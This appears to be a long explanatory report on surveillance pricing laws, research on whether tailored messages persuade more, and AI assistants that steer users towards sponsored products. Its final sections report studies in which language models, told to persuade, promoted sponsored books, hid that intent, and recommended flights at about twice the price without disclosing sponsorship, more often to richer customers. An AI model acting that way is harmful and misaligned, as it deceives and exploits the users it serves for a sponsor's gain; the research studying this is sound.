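Several of the nine have denied personalising prices. Delta told Durbin that it has never used or tested fares that target customers with individual offers based on personal data. Walmart's chief executive said that the company does not set prices using customers' income, shopping history or willingness to pay. Target said only that it does not use personal information to *raise* prices, which does not rule out personalised discounts.

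In December 2025, the left-leaning policy group Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation into the grocery delivery company Instacart, together with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. They had 437 volunteers in four cities put the same products from the same shops into their Instacart carts at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest.

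Because the volunteers shopped simultaneously, ordinary changes in demand could not explain the differences. But the investigation did not show that Instacart used personal data to set the prices. Instacart said the variation came from random tests, and it ended the tests later that month. A law that covers only personalised pricing might not have protected shoppers who paid 23% more for the same food. AB 2564, a California bill introduced in February 2026, expressly exempted random price variation online.

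The evidence that location affects prices is more direct. In 2025, a San Francisco news site found that hotel booking sites charged more for the same New York rooms when a browser appeared to be in San Francisco rather than Phoenix or the Midwest (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors over an app that showed shoppers different prices inside a store and in its car park.

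The best-known allegation of exploitation is that a large ride-hailing company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. New York City's council cited a whistleblower from the company for this claim. It is harder to assess because the whistleblower is unnamed and, as Smalley notes, public evidence of surveillance pricing is generally limited.

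### Prices that follow neighbourhood and race

Postcodes correlate with race, so a seller that sets prices by location can end up charging racial groups differently. In 2015 ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a test preparation company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said its prices reflected local costs and competition, and ProPublica found no evidence that the company meant to charge Asian families more.

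In 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* found a similar pattern at the office supplies chain Staples, whose website tended to offer lower prices to people who lived near a rival's store. Areas with lower prices had higher average incomes, presumably because rivals had opened more stores in richer places. Staples had a commercial reason to cut prices where it faced competition, but the people who paid more were poorer on average.

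Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan (2021) analysed more than 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago and found higher fares in neighbourhoods with larger non-white populations and more poverty. The city's data contain no information about individual riders, so the study could not show that anyone's profile affected a fare. Dynamic pricing could produce the same pattern if those neighbourhoods had a shortage of drivers. All three investigations found unequal prices, but none showed that a company had used a customer's race or estimated what an individual was willing to pay.

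### New York's notice and the challenge to it

New York was the first state to act. Since 10 November 2025, its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required sellers to put a notice next to each personalised price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Under the Act, personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. The state's attorney general must send a warning before seeking up to $1,000 for each violation.

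The law exempts insurers and certain financial institutions, so the lender that raises Ruth's interest rate because she seems desperate may not have to tell her. It also exempts some discounts for existing subscribers, and fares for which ride-hailing companies use location data only to measure distance and time.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued before the law took effect, arguing that the notice violates retailers' right to free speech. Its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) makes two complaints about the wording. The first is that "personal data" suggests income or health records, when the retailer may have used only loyalty club membership or the contents of a virtual cart. The second is that the notice suggests the seller raised the price, when retailers mostly use data to send the kind of coupons that shops have always offered.

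Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. American courts usually allow the government to require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Rakoff reasoned that the notice is necessarily accurate, because sellers must display it only when an algorithm has used personal data to set the price. He also said the retailers were speculating about how customers would interpret it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces much of the ruling.

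The retailers appealed. According to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*, the attorney general replied that retailers are free to add their own explanation, and that the notice helps customers check whether they are paying more than others. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

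The retailers are right that the notice does not reveal whether a price went up or down. Their claim that they mostly lower prices is less helpful than it sounds, because it depends on the price they start from. The software shop could list its product at $60, send discount codes to everyone except people like Ruth, and truthfully say that it used data only to cut prices. Ruth would still pay $20 more than if the shop charged everyone the same price.

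The FTC's proposed policy of August 2026 avoids this problem because it covers discounts and coupons as well as prices. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that sellers would have to disclose the basis for the personalisation and the types of data they used. Sellers that did not could face action for unfair or deceptive conduct. The FTC says it has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

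### From notices to bans

In 2026 three states went beyond disclosure, and New York's legislature voted to do the same. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* sets out how the rules differ:

| Law | Takes effect | Who or what it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 1 October 2026 | Untaxed food from large food shops and delivery services | No higher price for an individual based on personal data |
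| Connecticut | 1 July 2027 | Retailers, delivery services and other online sellers | A ban for retailers and delivery services, and a notice for the others |
| New Jersey | 1 August 2027 | Groceries, including household, beauty and pet products | No price differences based on personal data |
| New York's One Fair Price Act (awaiting the governor) | 180 days after becoming law | Most businesses | A ban on personalised prices and on using data to set them |

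Connecticut's notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Sellers do not have to display it beside a discount or a genuine market price, which addresses the retailers' complaint about New York's wording but also gives sellers more reason to describe their lower prices as discounts.

Maryland's ban on using personal data to raise food prices protects "a single consumer". An earlier version also mentioned groups, but legislators dropped it. A shop might therefore argue that it can charge more to everyone its model labels as short of time. This could be a large gap, since most personalisation puts people into small groups. New Jersey and Connecticut cover groups as well as individuals.

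Maryland's law also bars covered shops from using data that reveal a legally protected trait, even by implication, if the effect is to deny someone an advantage that others get. The words "by implication" could cover some proxies for these traits. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a shop that corrects a violation within 45 days of a warning faces no penalty.

All these laws allow some discounts. New Jersey, for example, permits a discount if the seller publishes the conditions and offers it to everyone who meets them. If Ben is a student, he can still get the product for $4 through a student discount. If he doesn't qualify for any such discount, the seller cannot use his browsing history to offer him a lower price, and he may go without the product. Bans would therefore deprive some people of a price they can afford, although no one has measured how many.

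New York's One Fair Price Act, which the legislature passed on 4 June 2026, would replace the state's notice requirement with a general ban on personalised prices. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, sellers could no longer set individual prices using data such as purchase history, browsing history, real-time location and income. Loyalty schemes, coupons and discounts for groups such as veterans could continue under certain conditions. The bill also makes exceptions for some insurance and for prices based on creditworthiness.

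Fines would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if that is greater. Legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill. Smalley reported that it was still unsigned on 13 November, and no decision appears to have been announced since. She could sign it on condition that legislators amend it next year, as she did with at least five of 61 other bills she decided in November, according to Clark (2026) in *Full list*.

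Cities have acted faster. Seattle enacted a ban on surveillance pricing in October, and New York City's council passed one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that the city could fine companies up to $1,000 per transaction.

Supporters of a ban argue that notifying customers about personalised pricing does not stop it. EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) calls the disclosure law a good first step but says a ban will protect people much more effectively, because personalised pricing exploits them when they are most vulnerable and can discriminate by race. A customer who cannot leave home or has only one ride-hailing app gains little from a notice because she cannot switch to another seller.

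A ban is also more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than a notice requirement, because courts review restrictions on commercial speech more strictly than required factual disclosures. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of another New York law, which stopped landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized*, explains that the judge treated those recommendations as commercial speech, and suggests that the One Fair Price Act could be vulnerable to the same argument. The state would then have to show a reasonable fit between the ban and its goals. However, Caproni called her decision a "close call", and it concerned software that the state alleged coordinated rents between landlords, not software that estimates what one customer will pay.

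## Whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive

A seller that charges everyone the same price can still use a person's profile to decide what to say to them, as the college does when it picks one of its three adverts for Ruth. The tailoring gain is how much more persuasive this is than sending everyone the best single advert.

### How to measure the tailoring gain

Let τ(m, x) be the effect of message m on people with profile x, such as the number of points by which it raises their support for a policy. Let E mean the average over everyone in the audience. The tailoring gain is

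E[max over m of τ(m, x)] − max over m of E[τ(m, x)].

The first term is the average effect when each profile receives the message that works best for it. The second is the average effect of the single message that works best across the whole audience.

Suppose a campaign has two messages, and its audience consists of two equal groups.

| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average effect |
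|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| B | 3 points | 4 points | 3.5 points |

If the campaign can send only one message, it should send A, which moves people by 4 points on average. With perfect profiles, it can send A to group 1 and B to group 2, which moves people by 5 points on average. Tailoring therefore adds 1 point, and the campaign can get the other 4 without personal data.

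Even when people respond very differently to a message, tailoring won't make persuasion more effective if that message is still the best one for everyone. Kaptein and Eckles found that appeals that worked on average seemed to backfire with many individuals. To gain from tailoring, a sender would also need a different appeal that works better on those individuals and a way to identify them.

Errors in the profiles quickly reduce the gain from tailoring. Sending the wrong message lowers the effect by 3 points in group 1 and 2 points in group 2, or 2.5 on average. If 20% of the profiles in each group are wrong, the average effect falls from 5 points to 4.5, which halves the gain. At 40% the gain disappears, and above that the campaign would do better to send everyone message A. Some data brokers' profiles identified people no more accurately than random selection, so they would be too inaccurate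 for this campaign to use.

An experiment can also exaggerate the benefit of tailoring by choosing a weak comparison. In the example, perfect tailoring moves people by 5 points, and its apparent benefit depends on what the other participants receive:

| What the comparison group receives | Average effect | Apparent benefit of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 points | 5 points |
| The wrong message for each group | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
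| A or B at random | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
| The best single message | 4 points | 1 point |

Only the comparison in the last row measures how much more persuasive tailoring makes a message. Several of the best-known results in this field are based on the other comparisons.

### The dispute over psychological targeting

In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues reported three advertising campaigns on Facebook that had reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers aimed their adverts at people who liked pages popular with, for example, extraverts or introverts. Adverts that matched the audience's extraversion or openness to new experiences got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or standard ones. Whether such targeting worked became a political question a few months later,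 when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that advertised its ability to target voters by personality, had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles.

The 50% figure came from a campaign for a beauty retailer that compared matched adverts with mismatched ones. This comparison can make the benefit look much larger than the tailoring gain, as in the second row of the table above.

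Dean Eckles, who helped to develop the idea of persuasion profiles, raised a more basic objection in 2018 with the marketing researchers Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson. They pointed out that Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw which advert. Suppose half of the extraverted audience are keen online shoppers. If Facebook's model shows the extraverted advert mostly to them and the introverted advert mostly to the others, the extraverted advert will sell more even if its wording makes no difference. The same process gave job adverts with identical targeting different audiences. Facebook's selection could also have hidden part of a real effect, and we can't tell from the campaign results which happened.

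Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning messages at random in a survey, although people may pay more attention to messages in a survey than to adverts in their feed. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) did this with American political adverts and came close to measuring how much tailoring alone adds to persuasion. They tested a set of adverts, then used machine learning to predict which would work best on which kind of person. When all the adverts were about the same policy, choosing them this way was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, which included sending everyone the best single advert.

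That is a large gain compared with 25% in the two-message example. However, it appeared mainly for one of the two policies they tested, and it was smaller when they used the same method to choose which policy to discuss with each person. Matching adverts on several traits worked no better than matching on one, so a campaign might get most of the benefit of tailoring from a single fact, such as party membership, which many campaigns already know.

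Language models then made it possible to write a new message for each person instead of choosing one from a set. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 demographic and political facts about people and had it write each one a political message in real time. Across 8,587 participants, the tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that tailoring helped.

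Matz and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year. They had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality, political ideology or moral values, and found these more persuasive than messages that did not match. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) points out that the evidence for tailoring consists partly of people's own ratings of how persuasive a message is. A person can find a message persuasive without changing their mind.

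The two teams also used different data. Jacob Teeny and Matz argued that matching a message to someone's age or party should not help if the person cares little about them, and that matching it to personality or moral values should work better. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) suggests that such differences in data may explain some of the conflicting results.

### Debates and conversations with AI

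The most often quoted figure for AI comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Each of 900 participants had a short online debate with either another person or GPT-4, on a question such as whether the United States should keep the penny. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

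The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data. The confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
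| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% increase in the odds is for GPT-4 with personal data relative to humans without it, so it combines the effect of changing the debater with the effect of supplying the data. Replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplied the odds by 1.219, and giving GPT-4 the data multiplied them by a further 1.487, for a total of 1.812. The estimated effect of tailoring alone is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

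The published article described this smaller difference as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* in September 2026 withdrew that description because a calculation error had given a P value of 0.04 instead of 0.07. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* also converts the 81.2% into how often the personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater, which was 64.4% of the time when the two debaters were not equally persuasive. The same conversion gives the personalised GPT-4 about 60% against the ordinary one, with an interval from 49% to 69%, so the profile could have been anywhere from useless to very useful.

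The interval is so wide partly because few people debated each version of GPT-4. An earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports 150 debates per version. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

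The researchers supplied personal data in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it into the model's instructions. They trained models on earlier conversations, along with those opinions and nine demographic and political facts about each person. They also used a second model, trained on the same kinds of data, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. None of these methods added more than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect.

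| Change to the AI | Compared with | Extra persuasion, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The AI without personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | An instruction to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | A smaller model | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |

*Post-training*, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, also mattered more than personal data. In the most effective version, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This added 2.32 points for openly available models and raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9. For leading commercial models, it added only 0.63 points on average, slightly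 more than personal data did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These results are consistent with the debate experiment, whose interval includes a very small effect. The larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that personal data help an AI persuade people about politics, but only slightly. Its newest models date from early 2025, but later models may make better use of a profile.

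Other well-known experiments with chatbots cannot show whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive because they lack an untailored comparison. In one, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months, but all the conversations were personalised. Yazan and colleagues describe a sequence of four experiments on political persuasion. An analysis of the first three identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but the fourth included people who received untailored replies and found no significant difference between the two approaches. Reviews provide little evidence on this question yet. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 estimates of how AI compares with human persuaders, only one of which involved personalisation.

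### Investments, advice and donations

Much of what Ruth might ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics. Several experiments from 2026 test tailoring on other subjects, with an untailored version for comparison:

- **Investments.** Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked American investors to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned to it in advance.
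- **Advice against experts.** Yazan and colleagues told people in Britain about a fictional city whose experts had recommended a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.
- **Donations.** Caffier and colleagues showed Americans six social media posts from cancer charities, and let them keep a bonus of 10 cents or divide it among the charities. Some posts suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some suited a different kind of reader, and some were generic.
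- **Body signals.** Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had people wear a virtual reality headset and talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size.

| Experiment | People | Compared with | Effect of tailoring (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 240 | Same evidence and recommendation, no demographic or value profile | Odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking multiplied by 2.04 (1.23 to 3.38) |
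| Advice against experts | 407 | Same arguments in the same neutral tone, no references to the person's background | About 7 points less persuasive out of 100 (roughly 0.5 to 13.5 less) |
| Donations, first experiment | 658 | Generic posts | No significant difference |
| Donations, second experiment | 642 | Generic posts | 0.12 standard deviations more (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Body signals | 24 | Same chatbot without the signals | 0.57 points more out of 7 (0.06 to 1.07) |

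The investment experiment provides the strongest evidence for a substantial effect. The AI had to connect every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, age or income, and appeal to their values. 59% of people changed their ranking with this tailoring, compared with 35% without it. People who received the tailored advice noticed that it was personal, but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Rahman and colleagues also tried matching the AI's style of speech to the person's personality, and found no effect that they could distinguish from chance.

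The plain version had a flat tone and no examples from anyone's life, so it was probably not the best generic message the AI could have given. A generic reply that asked people to think about their retirement might also have changed more minds than the plain version did. A third group whose replies drew on another person's profile would have shown how much of the effect depended on the facts being true of the listener.

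Tailoring made the assistant less persuasive in the flood experiment. The assistant said it would explain its answer in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then did so with analogies. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer than the plain ones, but the extra words added no information about floods. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding may have diluted the arguments. Tailoring no longer reduced persuasiveness when the assistant also used praise and emojis, but this combination was still no more persuasive than the plain assistant.

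In the second donation experiment, people gave 13.7% of their bonus to an average tailored post and 11.1% to a generic one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. This experiment reused the AI-written posts from the first but had new human-written ones, by members of the public writing for people like themselves. That change may explain why a gain appeared only the second time, but so may chance.

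Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than correctly tailored ones in both experiments. The researchers made the mismatches as large as possible, so an older, religious, right-wing man might get a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. Real errors would usually be smaller. In the second experiment, readers of the AI-written posts rated generic and correctly tailored ones almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, and wrongly tailored ones at 4.55. Judging by those ratings alone, a charity would gain nothing by tailoring its posts, and would make them less persuasive if its profiles were wrong.

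The body signals appear to have made the chatbot considerably more persuasive. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. But the chatbot that received the signals was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and these instructions may have caused some of the difference. It also asked fewer questions, which could have made it sound more confident. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would separate these explanations. The study had only 24 participants, so the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

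*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and human-written adverts for people high in openness or neuroticism. People chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study of appeals meant for everyone, such as authority and scarcity, they chose the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time. The first result shows that AI can write personality-matched adverts about as well as people can, but the study did not test whether such adverts are more persuasive than general ones.

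### Why the results differ

The gain from tailoring depends partly on the quality of the standard message. Suppose the campaign in the first example invents a message C that moves both groups by 5 points, making it the best single message. Perfect tailoring now sends A to group 1 and C to group 2, for an average of 5.5 points. The tailoring gain falls from 1 point to 0.5, even though the campaign has become more persuasive. If AI makes it easy to write an excellent message for everyone, personal data may add less than they did when standard messages were poor. Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to supply facts is one such improvement to the standard message, since it works without any information about the listener.

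How useful the data is also depends on the decision. A person's age and income affect how long they can leave money invested and how much they can afford to lose, so an adviser has good reason to mention them. A person's hobbies have no bearing on whether a city needs a flood budget. This difference may be why tailoring helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, although the two differed in many other ways. That explanation would also fit Teeny and Matz's argument that a trait has to matter to the person. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions, which should matter to them a great deal, and the gain was still small.

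Even relevant personal data help only if the system can use them to predict how a person will respond. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) recorded how the beliefs of 1,035 people changed when they asked an AI for everyday advice, such as how to deal with loneliness or whether to start investing. When leading language models predicted these changes, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation. Tailoring is harder still, because the system has to predict how a person's response to one message would differ from their response to another.

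The format matters because people reveal information in a conversation that a chatbot can use to tailor its replies. If Ruth tells a lender's chatbot that she is worried about the monthly payments, it can address that worry without having her profile, whereas the writer of an advert has to guess what worries her. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's doubts, and some from the extra time and information. Because the untailored chatbots could answer doubts too, the 0.43 points measure only what stored data add to a conversation that already adapts to the person. The same applies to the investment experiment, in which both versions of the AI had the person's first ranking and the reasons for it.

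Finally, the result can depend on what researchers measure. One might expect tailoring to change opinions more easily than choices, since opinions cost nothing to change, but the recent experiments show no such pattern:

- In the investment experiment, tailoring changed people's rankings but not their stated likelihood of buying the shares. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between the AI's favourite and least favourite share shifted by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without it.
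- In the flood experiment, tailoring changed people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.
- In the second donation experiment, tailored posts raised more money overall, but readers did not rate the AI-written ones as more persuasive.

A small shift in preference can reorder three similar shares, while a budget decision may change only after a large shift. An experiment that measures several outcomes is also more likely to find an effect by chance. Rahman and colleagues adjusted their analysis for this, and the effect on rankings remained significant.

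The experiments suggest that tailoring usually makes messages slightly more persuasive, sometimes has no effect, and makes them less persuasive when the profile is wrong or the personal references interfere with the message. The investment result is a plausible exception. It matters for someone in Ruth's position because it concerns money and the tailoring used facts that a lender would have.

### Small gains and large audiences

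A small average gain can still be worth a lot to the sender. Suppose an advert persuades 2% of those who see it to buy a product, and tailoring raises this to 2.1%. An advertiser that reaches 10 million people makes 10,000 extra sales. If an AI writes the different versions for almost nothing, the profit from these sales may easily cover the cost of the data. In a close election, the same 0.1-point increase among 5 million voters would add 5,000 votes.

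For any one person, however, the tailored advert has raised the chance of buying by one in a thousand. The difference was smaller still in the beauty campaign of 2017, which reached about 3.1 million people and led to about 390 purchases. If matched and mismatched adverts reached equal numbers of people, a 50% advantage means roughly 234 purchases against 156, or 5 extra purchases for every 100,000 people who saw a matched advert. A retailer would be pleased with 50% more sales, but nearly everyone who saw the adverts bought nothing, whether or not the advert was matched to them.

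The gains from tailoring seen in experiments may also shrink when everyone tailors. People in the donation experiments had only 10 cents to give, so money they gave to a charity with a tailored post could not go to the others. If all six charities had tailored their posts equally well, each might have received the same share as before. Two political parties that target the same undecided voters could likewise cancel out each other's gains, though both would still have collected those voters' data.

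An average also does not show how the effect is distributed. The gain of 0.43 points could mean that using personal data moved everyone by 0.43 points, or that it moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and had no effect on the rest. The second would be far more worrying, especially if those people were unusually anxious or short of money. Researchers cannot tell which happened by watching individuals change their minds, because they cannot observe how the same person would have responded to the other message at the same moment.

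The experiments so far have mostly recruited broad samples of adults, which can hide a large effect on a small group. If a tailored loan advert moved 1% of people by an extra 20 points and nobody else, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, and most of these experiments would have missed it. Researchers could test for such effects by choosing a group in advance, such as people with unpaid debts, and randomly giving its members either the tailored message or the best standard one. The experiments have also mostly measured a single encounter, which leaves out anything a system could learn from months of one person's responses.

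## AI assistants that steer users towards sponsored products

In the experiments on tailoring, researchers chose what the AI would argue for, but an advertiser could pay to make that choice in a commercial assistant. The assistant might then recommend one lender over another because of the payment, while the user thinks the advice is neutral.

### How a conversation differs from an advert on a page

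A chatbot can learn much more about a user than a search engine can from a few words, because she may tell it that she works nights, can afford $80 a month and worries that a lender will turn her down. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that people write longer requests to chatbots than to search engines and refine them over several messages.

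The other difference is that one model can answer Ruth's question, choose which loans to mention and describe each one. On a search page she can skip the adverts and read the other results, but if a lender has paid for a favourable description inside the model's answer, she has no separate advert to skip. The model can also respond to her worry about monthly payments in a way that benefits the sponsor, by suggesting a longer loan, which lowers each payment but usually raises the total she repays.

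A company can put advertising into an assistant in at least three ways:

- **A labelled advert beside an independent answer.** The model answers as it would have anyway, and a separate system adds an advert.
- **Paid placement in a list.** Sponsored products appear first, but the model describes every product neutrally.
- **A model told to persuade.** The company instructs the model to favour sponsored products in what it writes.

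Users may not be able to detect the third design from the quality of the answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include adverts in their replies lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

### The sponsored book experiments

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared paid placement and active persuasion with an ordinary search page. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The researchers randomly selected one in five of the books to be sponsored, so on average the sponsored books suited the readers no better than the others.

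People in the chat versions talked to one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each catalogue search gave the model the five books closest to the request, one of them sponsored. The first experiment (1,209 people) tested the first three versions in the table, and the second (803 people) tested the other two.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
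|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with the sponsored book first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasion with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with a model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

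Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chat made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade users added another 34.4 points. The five models did not differ significantly.

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The samples were small, so the true reduction could have been about 12 points, and the result does not show that labels are useless. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different people. More than half of the people who were warned still chose a sponsored book.

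The researchers measured detection by asking people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the model persuaded openly but without labels, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. When it hid its intent, 14.6% noticed. Most people therefore failed because they did not suspect the assistant, not because they suspected the wrong books.

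The models told to persuade praised nearly every sponsored book and wrote an average of 67 more words about it than about the alternatives. They often described the other books flatly or added a caveat. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model played down the alternatives in these ways. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this does not prove that the tactics caused the choice. The models rarely made up claims, so a rule against false claims would miss most of this persuasion.

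### What the readers' choices reveal

Before learning about the sponsorship, people could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had made people really want the sponsored books. Few people may instead have cared much which book they got, since most chose the $1 even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

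The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. They had known that some books were sponsored, but apparently not how strongly the model had promoted them.

The steering probably did these readers little harm, because every book the model received closely matched their request and none cost more than $10. Getting Ruth to take an expensive loan when a cheaper one is available could be much harder.

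The study also did not isolate the effect of stored personal data, because no version of the experiment varied what the model knew about the reader. The models often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes, but the 61.2% figure does not show how much this tailoring helped. An assistant might steer people more effectively if it had their profiles and promoted products that suited them, but the researchers did not test this.

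### When the sponsored product costs twice as much

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would favour a sponsor at the customer's expense. Each of 23 models played a travel assistant on a booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The site asked the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price.

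Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. No real customers took part, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow the advice.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. On average, about 65% of the responses that did so failed to disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

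*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten openly available models that the original study had not tested and two older OpenAI models that it had. The openly available models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models recommended it 53.0% of the time.

These percentages depend partly on how the researchers classified the replies. GPT-4o, another language model, read each reply and decided which flight it recommended. When two other models classified the same replies from the openly available models, the average rose from 47% to 65% with one and 71% with the other. The finding that many models favour sponsors is more reliable than any exact rate.

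### Different advice for richer and poorer customers

The original study gave the simulated customers jobs and circumstances that suggested they were rich or poor. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of the richer customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the replication, all ten openly available models recommended the expensive flight more often to richer customers, but the gap was statistically significant for only three of them individually.

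Maier and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, exactly how much money the customer had and how much commission the site would earn. At a commission of 1%, its recommendations changed as follows:

| Customer's wealth | Recommended the expensive flight |
|---|---|
| $500 | 15% |
| $5,000 | 71% |
| $50,000 | 78% |
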